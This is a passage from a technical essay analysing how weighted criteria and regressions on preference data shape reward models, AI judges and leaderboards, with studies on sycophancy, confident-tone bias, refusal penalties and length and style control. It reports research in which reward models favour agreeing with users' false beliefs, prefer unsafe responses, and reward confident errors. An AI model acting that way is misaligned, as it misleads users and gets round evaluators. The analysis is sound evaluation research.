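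Much of the disagreement disappears if we add the weights on similar criteria, as the earlier point about correlated criteria suggests. Detail and specificity together get 0.33 with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 with Flan-T5. Helpfulness, relevance, context and intent, which all concern whether the response serves the person who asked, together get 0.35 with GPT-3.5 and 0.43 with Flan-T5. The two fits mostly differ in how the weight for the same preference is divided among the questions. Ease of reading is an exception, because the weights on its two criteria add up to 0.25 with GPT-3.5 but cancel out with Flan-T5.

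The Flan-T5 weights penalise relevance and readability, though few developers would defend this and raters probably didn't dislike either quality. Once the context and detail scores have accounted for most of an answer's quality, the variation left in the relevance score may be mainly scoring error. The negative weight on individual preferences, which appears with both scorers, may simply come from a reversed scale. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) reprints the rubric with the ends of that scale swapped, so that a 10 means ignoring the user's preferences. If the original scorers used that version, a negative weight is expected.

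With both scorers, the regression gives positive weights to length and to not being too long. The two weights are compatible if raters liked longer responses up to a point. But the weight on length was fitted to the labels, and nobody decided that a longer answer should score higher for its length alone.

### Helpfulness as a criterion

With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the regression gives the largest weight to helpfulness, which is nominally one criterion but close to a holistic judgment. Go and colleagues call it a "holistic feature" and describe both datasets as comparisons of helpfulness. When GPT-3.5 scored this feature, it was therefore answering nearly the same question as the raters.

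A holistic item hides weights inside a score. Suppose GPT-3.5's helpfulness score rises by 0.5 for each unit of accuracy and by 0.3 for each unit of flattery. The total then rewards accuracy by

0.187 + 0.246 × 0.5 = 0.310

and not by the 0.187 in the table. It also rewards flattery by 0.246 × 0.3, or about 0.07, although no criterion measures flattery. The values 0.5 and 0.3 are made up for illustration, and a reader cannot recover the real ones from the published weights.

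Go and colleagues also measured how much the other criteria add. Picking responses by Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone gave a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.742 for all 14 features and 0.588 for the neural network. With a single criterion, only the sign of the weight needs fitting, because any positive weight gives the same ranking. So about three-quarters of the improvement over the neural network came from asking a language model one holistic question, using almost no information from the preference data.

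They interpret the remaining 0.035 as a benefit of splitting the judgment, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference could easily be chance. Six features scored 0.754, slightly better than 14, but that difference is also within the error. Every set they tried included helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how well the narrower criteria would do without it.

With Flan-T5, helpfulness gets a weight of only 0.037, but context may be a holistic item too. In another published example, GPT-3.5 scored an answer to "What is a blizzard warning?" three standard deviations above average on context. The question contains no personal context to consider, so the score evidently reflects something more general about the answer. If Flan-T5 scored responses in the same way, much of the 0.420 weight on context is a weight on overall quality.

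Removing an obviously holistic item may therefore not be enough. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models, reports an extreme case. An AI judge scored 6.2 million responses on four aspects in separate requests, yet the correlations between the aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916. The average of the four scores is close to a single rating of quality, and most positive weightings would rank the responses similarly.

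### Criteria discovered automatically

Writing the questions by hand builds in the developers' assumptions about what people care about. Bravansky and colleagues had a language model find the criteria instead. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 preferred responses with five random others and listed features that set it apart. The researchers merged similar features, dropped rare ones and kept the 50 that most helped another model predict the text of the responses. To keep raters' biases out of the list, they did not select features by how well they predicted preferences. GPT-4o then scored responses on the features, and the researchers fitted the weights by regression.

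On HH-RLHF, the 50 features predicted 68.1% of held-out preferences, slightly less than the 68.9% for the 14 features from Go and colleagues. On SHP, the 50 features did better, at 67.9% against 65.9%. A list without an explicit helpfulness item can therefore predict preferences about as well as a list with one.

Bravansky and colleagues also published their largest weights for both datasets. On HH-RLHF these are 0.283 on educational content, −0.215 on implying a misunderstanding and 0.206 on clear sections. On SHP the largest is 0.217 on conveying surprise, and a playful tone gets 0.159. The weights aren't directly comparable because the features differ, but the raters clearly have different tastes. If tastes vary this much, it makes sense to fit weights separately for each setting, as Liang and colleagues later did for each writing task.

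Some of the SHP weights are clear candidates for reimported values. Admitting incomplete knowledge has a weight of −0.115, while a "definitive negative tone" has 0.122. These weights may reflect what does well in an online discussion, but an assistant trained on them would learn to hide its uncertainty. The ranking of the weights can also mislead. "Provides minimal detail" (−0.172) and "is longer and more detailed" (0.170) are opposite descriptions of much the same property. The effect of detail is therefore split between two weights, and detail probably matters more than surprise.

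None of the 50 features for either dataset concerns whether a response is true, probably because a model comparing unrelated texts detects style and topic more readily than errors. Accuracy is therefore left out of the regression, and the weight on educational content may reflect part of its effect. Other features are too narrow to be much use, such as lacking "detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits".

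Adding features can also improve prediction while making the choices worse. On SHP, increasing the number of discovered features from 14 to 50 raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9%, but the win rate, again with an AI judge, fell from 68.5% to 55%. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which presents a method for generating metrics that track human ratings, recommends having experts check for spuriously correlated metrics that the automatic filter misses.

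In 2026, Gaebler and colleagues went back to a written source for their criteria, but they used 89 criteria and required each to capture a single behaviour. They split helpfulness into several items, such as engagement with the user's final goals, but another of these items, "brilliant-friend engagement", is almost as broad as helpfulness itself. Their paper discusses only a few of the fitted weights, and the rest are in a public data release.

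They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours cannot get negative weights and undesirable ones cannot get positive weights, with similar results. This constraint would rule out the Flan-T5 penalties on relevance and readability, but it would still allow a desirable criterion to get a positive weight that comes from something else.

The holistic problem is harder to detect in their design because the same model scored the responses on the 89 criteria and ranked them to supply the labels. A halo effect could therefore raise both a response's scores and its rank, making the criteria seem to explain the model's preferences better than they do. Go and colleagues used human labels, which at least came from someone other than the scorer.

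## Crowd ratings regressed on ten types of error

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) also collected the criteria and the verdicts from separate groups of crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks). One group marked whether each response contained each of ten types of error. The other rated the same responses from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Regressing the ratings on the errors estimates how many points each type of error lowers the rating.

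Hosking and colleagues used the regression to find out what a single human rating captures, not to build a scorer. Developers at the time commonly treated human ratings as the gold standard for testing models and increasingly trained on them.

They collected 900 texts, some from four language models of the time and some written by humans as references. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or answered a how-to question. They fitted the weights with Lasso regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, so weak predictors get a weight of exactly zero. In the table, each weight is the number of points an error takes off the rating. The last column gives the loss in quality that the penalty cancels, which matters when interpreting weights of zero.

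| Error | Share of outputs | Fitted weight | Loss cancelled by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Breaks formatting or length requirements | 2.6% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Goes off topic | 5.2% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| States something false | 6.0% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Misrepresents the request (inconsistency) | 5.7% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Repeats itself | 2.8% | above 0 | 0.36 |
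| Contradicts itself | 1.6% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Has language mistakes (fluency) | 1.1% | 0 | 0.91 |
| Exceeds a chatbot's scope | 0.7% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Is harmful | 0.3% | 0 | 3.6 |

A refusal lowers the crowd rating almost three times as much as a factual error does. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) finds the large weight on refusals understandable, since it is annoying when a chatbot won't explain how to bake a banana cake, but calls the low weight on factuality "quite concerning".

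Raters can only penalise errors they notice, so the low weight doesn't show that they are indifferent to the truth. A rater who takes off 1.4 points for every false claim they spot, but spots only one in four, takes off an average of 0.35 points per false claim. The regression cannot separate how much raters mind an error from how often they notice it. They probably noticed few errors, because they had little time. They earned 30 pence for rating two responses, which at the median rate of just over £13 an hour allows about 80 seconds, hardly enough to read both.

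### Why harm got a weight of zero

Hosking and colleagues explain that the four error types with no weight were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of outputs. Their figures show two of the four slightly above 1%, but harm occurred in only two or three of 900 outputs. Unlike the threats in the earlier example, harm did vary, but so rarely that the penalty alone could reduce its weight to zero.

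If the error types are uncorrelated, and the penalty setting of 0.01 has its usual meaning in Python software, then

fitted weight = loss in quality − 0.01 / (p(1 − p))

where p is the share of outputs with the error. If the result is negative, the weight is zero. For harm, p is about 0.0028, so the formula subtracts 3.6 points. But the average output scored 3.65 and the lowest possible rating is 1, so a harmful response could score at most about 2.7 points below average. The weight on harm would have been zero even if every rater had given every harmful response the lowest mark.

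The zero weight on self-contradiction is also uninformative. A contradiction could have lowered a rating by up to 0.65 points and still received a weight of zero, while the weight on factual errors is 0.53 points after adding back the cancelled loss. Raters may therefore have minded contradictions more than false statements. The larger weight on refusals than on factual errors is better supported. Refusals were nearly as rare as contradictions, and adding back the cancelled losses gives 1.5 points for refusals and 0.53 for factual errors, still a ratio of almost three to one.

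If a developer used these weights to score responses, a model trained on the scores would lose nearly a point for refusing a request that a marker thought reasonable, but nothing for giving dangerous instructions. Hosking and colleagues don't suggest doing this, and they stress that the rare errors still matter outside their tests.

Dropping the penalty would produce a weight for harm, but it would be based on two or three responses. It would be better to add prompts that elicit harmful answers, or to have someone state the weight instead of fitting it. The problem has probably grown since 2023, because newer models make fewer of these mistakes and the same regression would give more error types a weight of zero.

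### Answers to a different question

Hosking and colleagues also included "distractor" pairs, in which both responses came from the same model but one answered a different prompt. These were partly an attention check, and raters scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time.

The distractors also test whether people can judge one criterion at a time. The instructions told markers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant response, which should pass on both factuality and self-contradiction. Markers nevertheless flagged the distractors more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. They also correctly flagged them more often as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, while their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed.

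Hosking and colleagues suspect that markers form a quick impression of a response and then expect a bad one to contain errors. This would be a halo effect in the judgments of individual error types, and it would be stronger for errors that are harder to check. Markers agreed on refusal, which is obvious at a glance, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but at only 0.64 on factuality, which takes work to check.

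The markers may instead have confused neighbouring criteria and called an answer false because it didn't address the question. The instructions make this less likely but don't rule it out. The effect on the weights would be much the same. About 5% of ordinary outputs also go off topic, and if markers sometimes flag these as false, the weight on factuality includes part of the raters' dislike of irrelevance. The true weight could then be even lower than 0.35.

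Marking the errors also influenced the overall ratings. The error markers then scored each response's quality, and in almost every case their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than did the scores of people who had not looked for errors. The error markers ranked the human-written references last of the five sources, by a tiny margin, while the other group ranked them third. This supports having different people mark errors and rate overall quality.

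### Confident text

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment because they suspected that people believe a claim more readily when it sounds confident. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. This produced 1,500 new outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and scored how assertive and complex the text was.

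A confident tone might also change how many errors a response contains, so the researchers annotated 300 outputs themselves as a reference. The table gives the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

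Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, less than a third as many as in the cautious ones, whereas the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. Inconsistency shows the same pattern, and the crowdworkers also reported less repetition in assertive text. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

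The researchers' figures are rough because 300 outputs split across five instructions leave at most about 60 for each. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, and so could the difference between the baseline and the assertive version in how many errors the crowdworkers missed. The difference between cautious and assertive text is better supported, at a little over two standard errors. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

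The researchers assigned the instructions, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that the instruction *causes* crowdworkers to miss more errors. It is weaker evidence that tone is the reason, because the cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and an error may be easier to find in a short text.

Hosking and colleagues report average quality ratings of 2.95 for cautious responses, 3.75 for the baseline and 3.84 for assertive ones. Caution therefore lowered ratings by 0.8 points, while assertiveness raised them by only 0.09. Part of the drop came from refusals rather than from how confident the answers sounded, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. If a refusal lowers a rating by 1.5 points, as the first experiment suggests, the extra refusals explain about 0.3 points of the drop.

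Across the outputs, assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. This is weaker evidence about cause than the comparison between instructions. Raters may like confident text, confident answers may be better, or raters may judge an answer confident because it is good, which would be another halo effect. The instructions also made tone vary more than it normally would, so the correlation in everyday responses is probably lower. A cleaner test would present exactly the same claims in two tones.

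Training on human feedback may also make models more assertive. Raters found Meta's Llama 2 more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same quality rating. Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

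### How one bias gets in twice

A preference for confident text can affect both sides of the regression. It raises the text's quality ratings and lowers the number of errors that markers find in it. Using separate groups of raters and markers doesn't prevent this, since both groups read the same text and can be swayed by its tone.

Suppose half of all responses are confident and half are cautious, and 20% of each group contain a false claim. Error annotators catch 60% of the errors in cautious responses but only 10% in confident ones, so they flag 12% of cautious responses and 2% of confident ones. Quality raters ignore accuracy but score confident responses 0.8 points higher.

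Of the flagged responses, 86% are cautious, compared with 47% of the unflagged ones. The flagged responses therefore score lower by

0.8 × (0.86 − 0.47) ≈ 0.31

The regression gives factual errors a weight of 0.31, close to the 0.35 in the real data, even though no rater in the example cared about them. Tone probably explains much less of the real weight, because none of the instructions in the first experiment varied it. But the example shows that a plausible weight on factuality could be measuring a preference for confidence.

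Because of this bias, training on the score would teach a model to state its mistakes confidently. If all of the crowdworkers' flags in the second experiment were correct, they caught about 57% of the factual errors in cautious text and 9% in assertive text. With a weight of 0.35, a false claim would then lower the score by an average of 0.20 points in cautious text and 0.03 in assertive text.

Setting the weights by hand can remove a bias in the labels but not one in the marks, and raising the weight on factuality makes a bias in the marks worse. If a developer decides that 0.35 is too low and triples it, the advantage of sounding sure also triples, from 0.17 to 0.51 points.

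Having experts check the facts would improve the error marks, but the quality ratings would still favour confidence, and any criterion that tends to accompany a confident tone could absorb that effect. An evaluator can address this by adding confidence to the regression as a separate predictor. Hosking and colleagues released data that would allow an attempt at this, including ratings of confidence, style and detail that they collected in the first experiment but never used.

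### Halo effects in AI judges

AI judges seem to have problems related to those of crowd workers, even though fatigue and pay of 30 pence don't affect them. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that assess job interviews, every model tested scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276. So replacing the crowd with a language model may leave the preference for confidence in the labels.

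An earlier paper, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that AI judges confused one aspect with another. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found similar confusion in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style were all closely tied to the same underlying factor, with loadings of about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, while safety was almost unrelated to it, at 0.10.

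*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI judges on the same five criteria and found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. It also regressed each judge's overall verdict on its own criterion scores. The criteria left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning turned off, with the other judges in between. These judges are old, but the two results together make it hard to fit weights, because the criteria barely differ from one another and much of the verdict comes from noise or something outside the rubric.

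But correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because a good answer often *is* correct, complete and well written. Experiments that keep the response the same and change something irrelevant are more convincing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) told AI annotators that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model, and the endorsement shifted their judgments by 12 to 13 percentage points. A successful investor's backing might be real evidence about a business, though, so this isn't a perfect test. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides a cleaner case, in which an AI judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it scores at the same time.

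The strongest study of the halo effect itself is *LLM Judges as Raters*, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance and had 12 AI judges mark 2,377 essays. The judges' average correlation between traits, the 0.264 reported earlier, was well above that of one human group, but this comparison did not survive a further check. The AI judges had marked Portuguese essays on one set of traits, while the humans had marked English essays on another. When the AI judges marked the same English essays as the humans, on the same traits, the result reversed:

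| Essay set | AI judges, median | AI judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the new analysis estimated the humans and AI judges together. Because the measure is this sensitive, it is unclear whether humans or AI judges have the larger halo effect, and the paper leaves the question open. It does establish fairly well that AI judges have one too.

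The correlation may also partly reflect a judge's real disagreement with the others about how good an essay is. The paper's most useful test for evaluators avoids this problem by comparing the same judges on the same essays. Six of the cheaper judges scored the five traits of the Portuguese essays both in a single request and in five separate ones. Separate requests cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. About half of the measured effect therefore came from scoring the traits together. The rest may be real disagreement, or an overall impression that the judge forms again each time it reads the essay.

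## Putting the suspected bias into the regression: sycophancy, style and length

A regression can also expose a bias if the evaluator suspects it and includes it as a predictor. In the earlier example with confident text, factual errors got a weight of 0.31 only because the regression had no measure of tone. With tone added, the weight on errors would drop to zero and tone would get a weight of 0.8. Fitting can therefore reveal reimported values as well as introduce them. An evaluator who finds one can then delete its term and keep the other weights.

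### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, suspected that human feedback teaches AI assistants to agree with their users. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 24 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or more authoritative. A feature scores +1 if the first response has more of it, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are alike. Two of the features concern agreement, one with views the user states and one with views the user implies. The paper reports these two as a single effect, so it reports 23 effects in total.

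The model is a Bayesian logistic regression. It uses the same weighted sum as before but starts from a prior, an assumption about how large the weights are likely to be, and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one estimate. The model predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out preferences, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, a difference well within sampling error.

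Each feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone outranked it in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also had a positive effect, so a response that agreed with a user's mistake could make up through agreement what it lost in truthfulness.

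Sharma and colleagues checked these results by refitting the model with a sixth of the data removed, and again with each feature left out in turn. Agreement with the user remained among the most predictive features. Leaving out a feature simulates the effect of omitting a factor, but the test covers only factors that were already in the model.

Their prior assumes that most weights are very close to zero, which also makes rare features hard to detect, much as the penalty in the crowd-rating study did for harm. If the two responses differ on a feature in only 5% of pairs, raters have to favour it in more than about 63% of those pairs before its most probable weight moves away from zero. Users probably don't express an opinion in most requests, so the regression may have understated the effect of agreeing with users who do.

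The weight on agreement is harder to interpret. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's stated "preferences, biases, and beliefs". But a user who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference, and a response that respects it isn't sycophantic. The weight combines such cases with agreement with false claims.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separated these cases by whether the user's claim was valid. Across HH-RLHF and two other datasets, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can push models to agree in some cases, depending on the topic, the claim and how the labels were collected, but doesn't teach them to flatter in general. This seems a better reading of the 2023 result than that raters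 simply like sycophancy.

Still, some of the pressure favours falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared responses that agreed with responses that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 as ranked by another reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably on harder topics.

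### Features found automatically

Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2 suggest features and then chose a list, so their regression could not measure a bias missing from that list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the features from the responses themselves, in three steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair, the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in any one pair.
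2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model labels 300 other pairs using only that description. If its labels don't correlate with the feature's actual values, the researchers discard the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length as a control.

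The method doesn't use the labels until its last step, so a developer can also use the features to check which preferences a dataset could measure before paying anyone for labels. PRISM and Community Alignment both contain conversations about values, and their annotators received the same instructions. But PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to express diverse values and vary more in content.

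Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. The table gives some of the effects in five of them. An effect of +19 means that, at equal length, responses with the feature won 19 percentage points more often than responses without it. The Reddit data is SHP, which Go and colleagues also used. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users compare two anonymous models.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
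|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
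| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Raters preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting in every dataset, but most other preferences varied. HH-RLHF raters preferred a model to deflect unethical requests, while LMArena users voted heavily against refusals. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance, roughly the opposite of sycophancy, helped on Reddit but hurt on Community Alignment. Developers often train on a mix of such datasets, which combines these conflicting preferences.

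With about four active features per pair, the method achieved on average 67% of a neural reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, at least one active feature agreed with the annotator's written explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

But each effect comes from a separate regression that adjusts only for length, so it may include the effects of other features that tend to occur with it. Movva and colleagues sometimes checked for this. For example, LMArena users disliked responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and this remained true after controlling for refusals. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Accuracy is therefore omitted here, as it was from the features that Bravansky and colleagues discovered.

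They say they cannot be sure any feature causes raters to choose a response, but add that a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with the choice. This is a fair reply if the aim is to predict what training will do, but it doesn't help much with working out what raters value. The 34-point penalty on sustainability is an example. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, the responses seemed to bring up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

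### Changing the labels and the weights

Once a developer knows which pairs reflect an unwanted preference, they can change the labels on those pairs instead of adjusting a weight. Movva and colleagues did this with refusals on LMArena. They confirmed that in the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a harmful request while the other often complied, and that users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data.

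On a standard safety test, where guessing scores 25%, the reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. After 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities such as mathematics and following instructions. That is a large gain from a small edit, though the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The swapped labels express a value that the researchers imposed, rather than anyone's recorded preferences, because they judged the raters to be wrong.

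The same swap also changed the model rankings. Recalculating LMArena scores with the new labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its chance of beating an evenly matched model from 50% to 66%.

Some preferences are matters of taste, and a developer may want to keep the differences between people. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary by annotator. The weight on paragraphs over bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, almost twice that of the next feature. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Differences in how consistently annotators choose can't explain this split, because they can change a weight's size but not its sign.

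They then fitted a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 conversations per annotator, starting from the average weight. This improved a standard measure of prediction on the annotator's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but they adjusted only one weight, which they chose because it seemed harmless. A system that adapted every weight would also learn to tell people what they want to hear about politics.

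### Fitting a weight for length and dropping it

The other way to correct a bias is to fit a weight for it and then leave that term out of the score. If the term were left out of the regression instead, the weights on correlated criteria would absorb its effect.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and an AI judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge favoured long answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

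The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

P(model preferred) = σ(model + length + instruction)

The model term measures how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline. The length term is a fitted weight multiplied by the difference in length, rescaled so that an extra paragraph matters less when the gap is already large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting all three, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win probability for each instruction. The average estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length.

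For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, the win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model climbed 20 places. If we ignore the differences between instructions, the change in the total inside σ is

before: −1.67 = −0.84 (model) − 0.83 (length)

after: −0.84 = −0.84 (model) + 0 (length)

By this estimate, about half of the model's deficit came from writing shorter answers.

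The correction also made the scores harder to manipulate. The range of the baseline's win rate under different prompts shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction worked less well for other models. Asking the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to be detailed instead of concise still raised its corrected win rate from 21.6% to 33.8%. Part of that may be a real improvement, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

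Dubois and colleagues report that their correction raised the scores' correlation with LMArena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, and they take this as evidence that the corrected scores represent human judgment better. The increase has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. LMArena voters also like long answers, so a closer match to their ranking can't show that the correction removed all of the AI judge's preference for length. More likely, the judge gave length more weight than the voters did, and the correction removed the excess.

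The length weight can also be hard to identify. Suppose a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves its good answers at full length. Every loss then coincides with a short answer, so the regression can attribute the losses to either the model or the length. If it attributes them to length, the corrected score will be far too high. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, and the win rate went from 3.7% without the correction to 25.9% with it. They then added a small penalty on the length weight, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first when the data fit both explanations. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2% and barely affected entries that hadn't been manipulated. The penalty is a sensible choice, but it doesn't follow from the data.

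### Style control on LMArena

Human votes can be corrected in the same way. LMArena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which fits one strength for each model and uses no criteria. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four style features to the regression: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + … + γ₄ × bold difference)

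Each difference is divided by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The regression fits the models' strengths and the four style weights together. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, an answer whose length relative to its rival's was one standard deviation above average would win about 56% of the time.

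Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th to 18th place. It had shared 6th place with four other models on the published list, and the correction spread them out:

| Model, formerly 6th | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 |

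The order of the models depends on which terms the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th with neither correction, 14th with the length correction, 8th with the formatting correction and 10th with both. The ranks probably exaggerate the changes, because many models had similar scores and a small change in score could move a model past several others.

The practice has since spread. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a style-control step for a rival leaderboard. LMArena, now called Arena, still publishes style-controlled rankings of text models. In 2026, a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from the published data, and a staff member added it.

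Arena now also corrects for two biases unrelated to style. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. It found that voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. On 12 May, Arena added a predictor for each bias, with fitted weights that "absorb the biases".

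### What the correction leaves in

A correction removes only the biases included in the regression. A style feature left out can still raise a model's estimated strength, or the weight on a feature that tends to accompany it. When LMSYS included formatting but not length, the weight on lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists had been a preference for longer answers.

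Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, further expanded the list of named features to include the number of emojis and how positive the answer sounds, because they suspected that style goes beyond layout. Movva and colleagues report that LMArena voters also reward jokes and an informal tone, which these features leave out.

Adding a suspected bias to the regression doesn't guarantee that the correction removes all of it, either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested length-controlled AlpacaEval with a model trained to write to a requested length. Changing only the requested length moved the corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. One reason may be that a single weight on a single curve can't describe how much length matters for every question. The paper suggests stating the desired length in the instruction instead, so that responses can be judged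 on whether they meet it.

Dubois and colleagues respond to the wider objection by saying that evaluators can add other biases to the regression in the same way. This is true of any bias that someone suspects and can measure. Automatic discovery can help evaluators find biases they hadn't suspected, but it missed accuracy, so it will probably miss some biases too.

### What the correction takes out

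Dropping the length term can also remove real quality. Suppose model A's answers are one unit longer than model B's on average and half a unit more complete. In any given match, each extra unit of length also comes with half a unit of completeness. Now compare two groups of voters. One group gives completeness a weight of 1 and ignores length. The other gives length a weight of 0.5 and ignores completeness. A's average advantage is

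voters who care about completeness: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

voters who care about length: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

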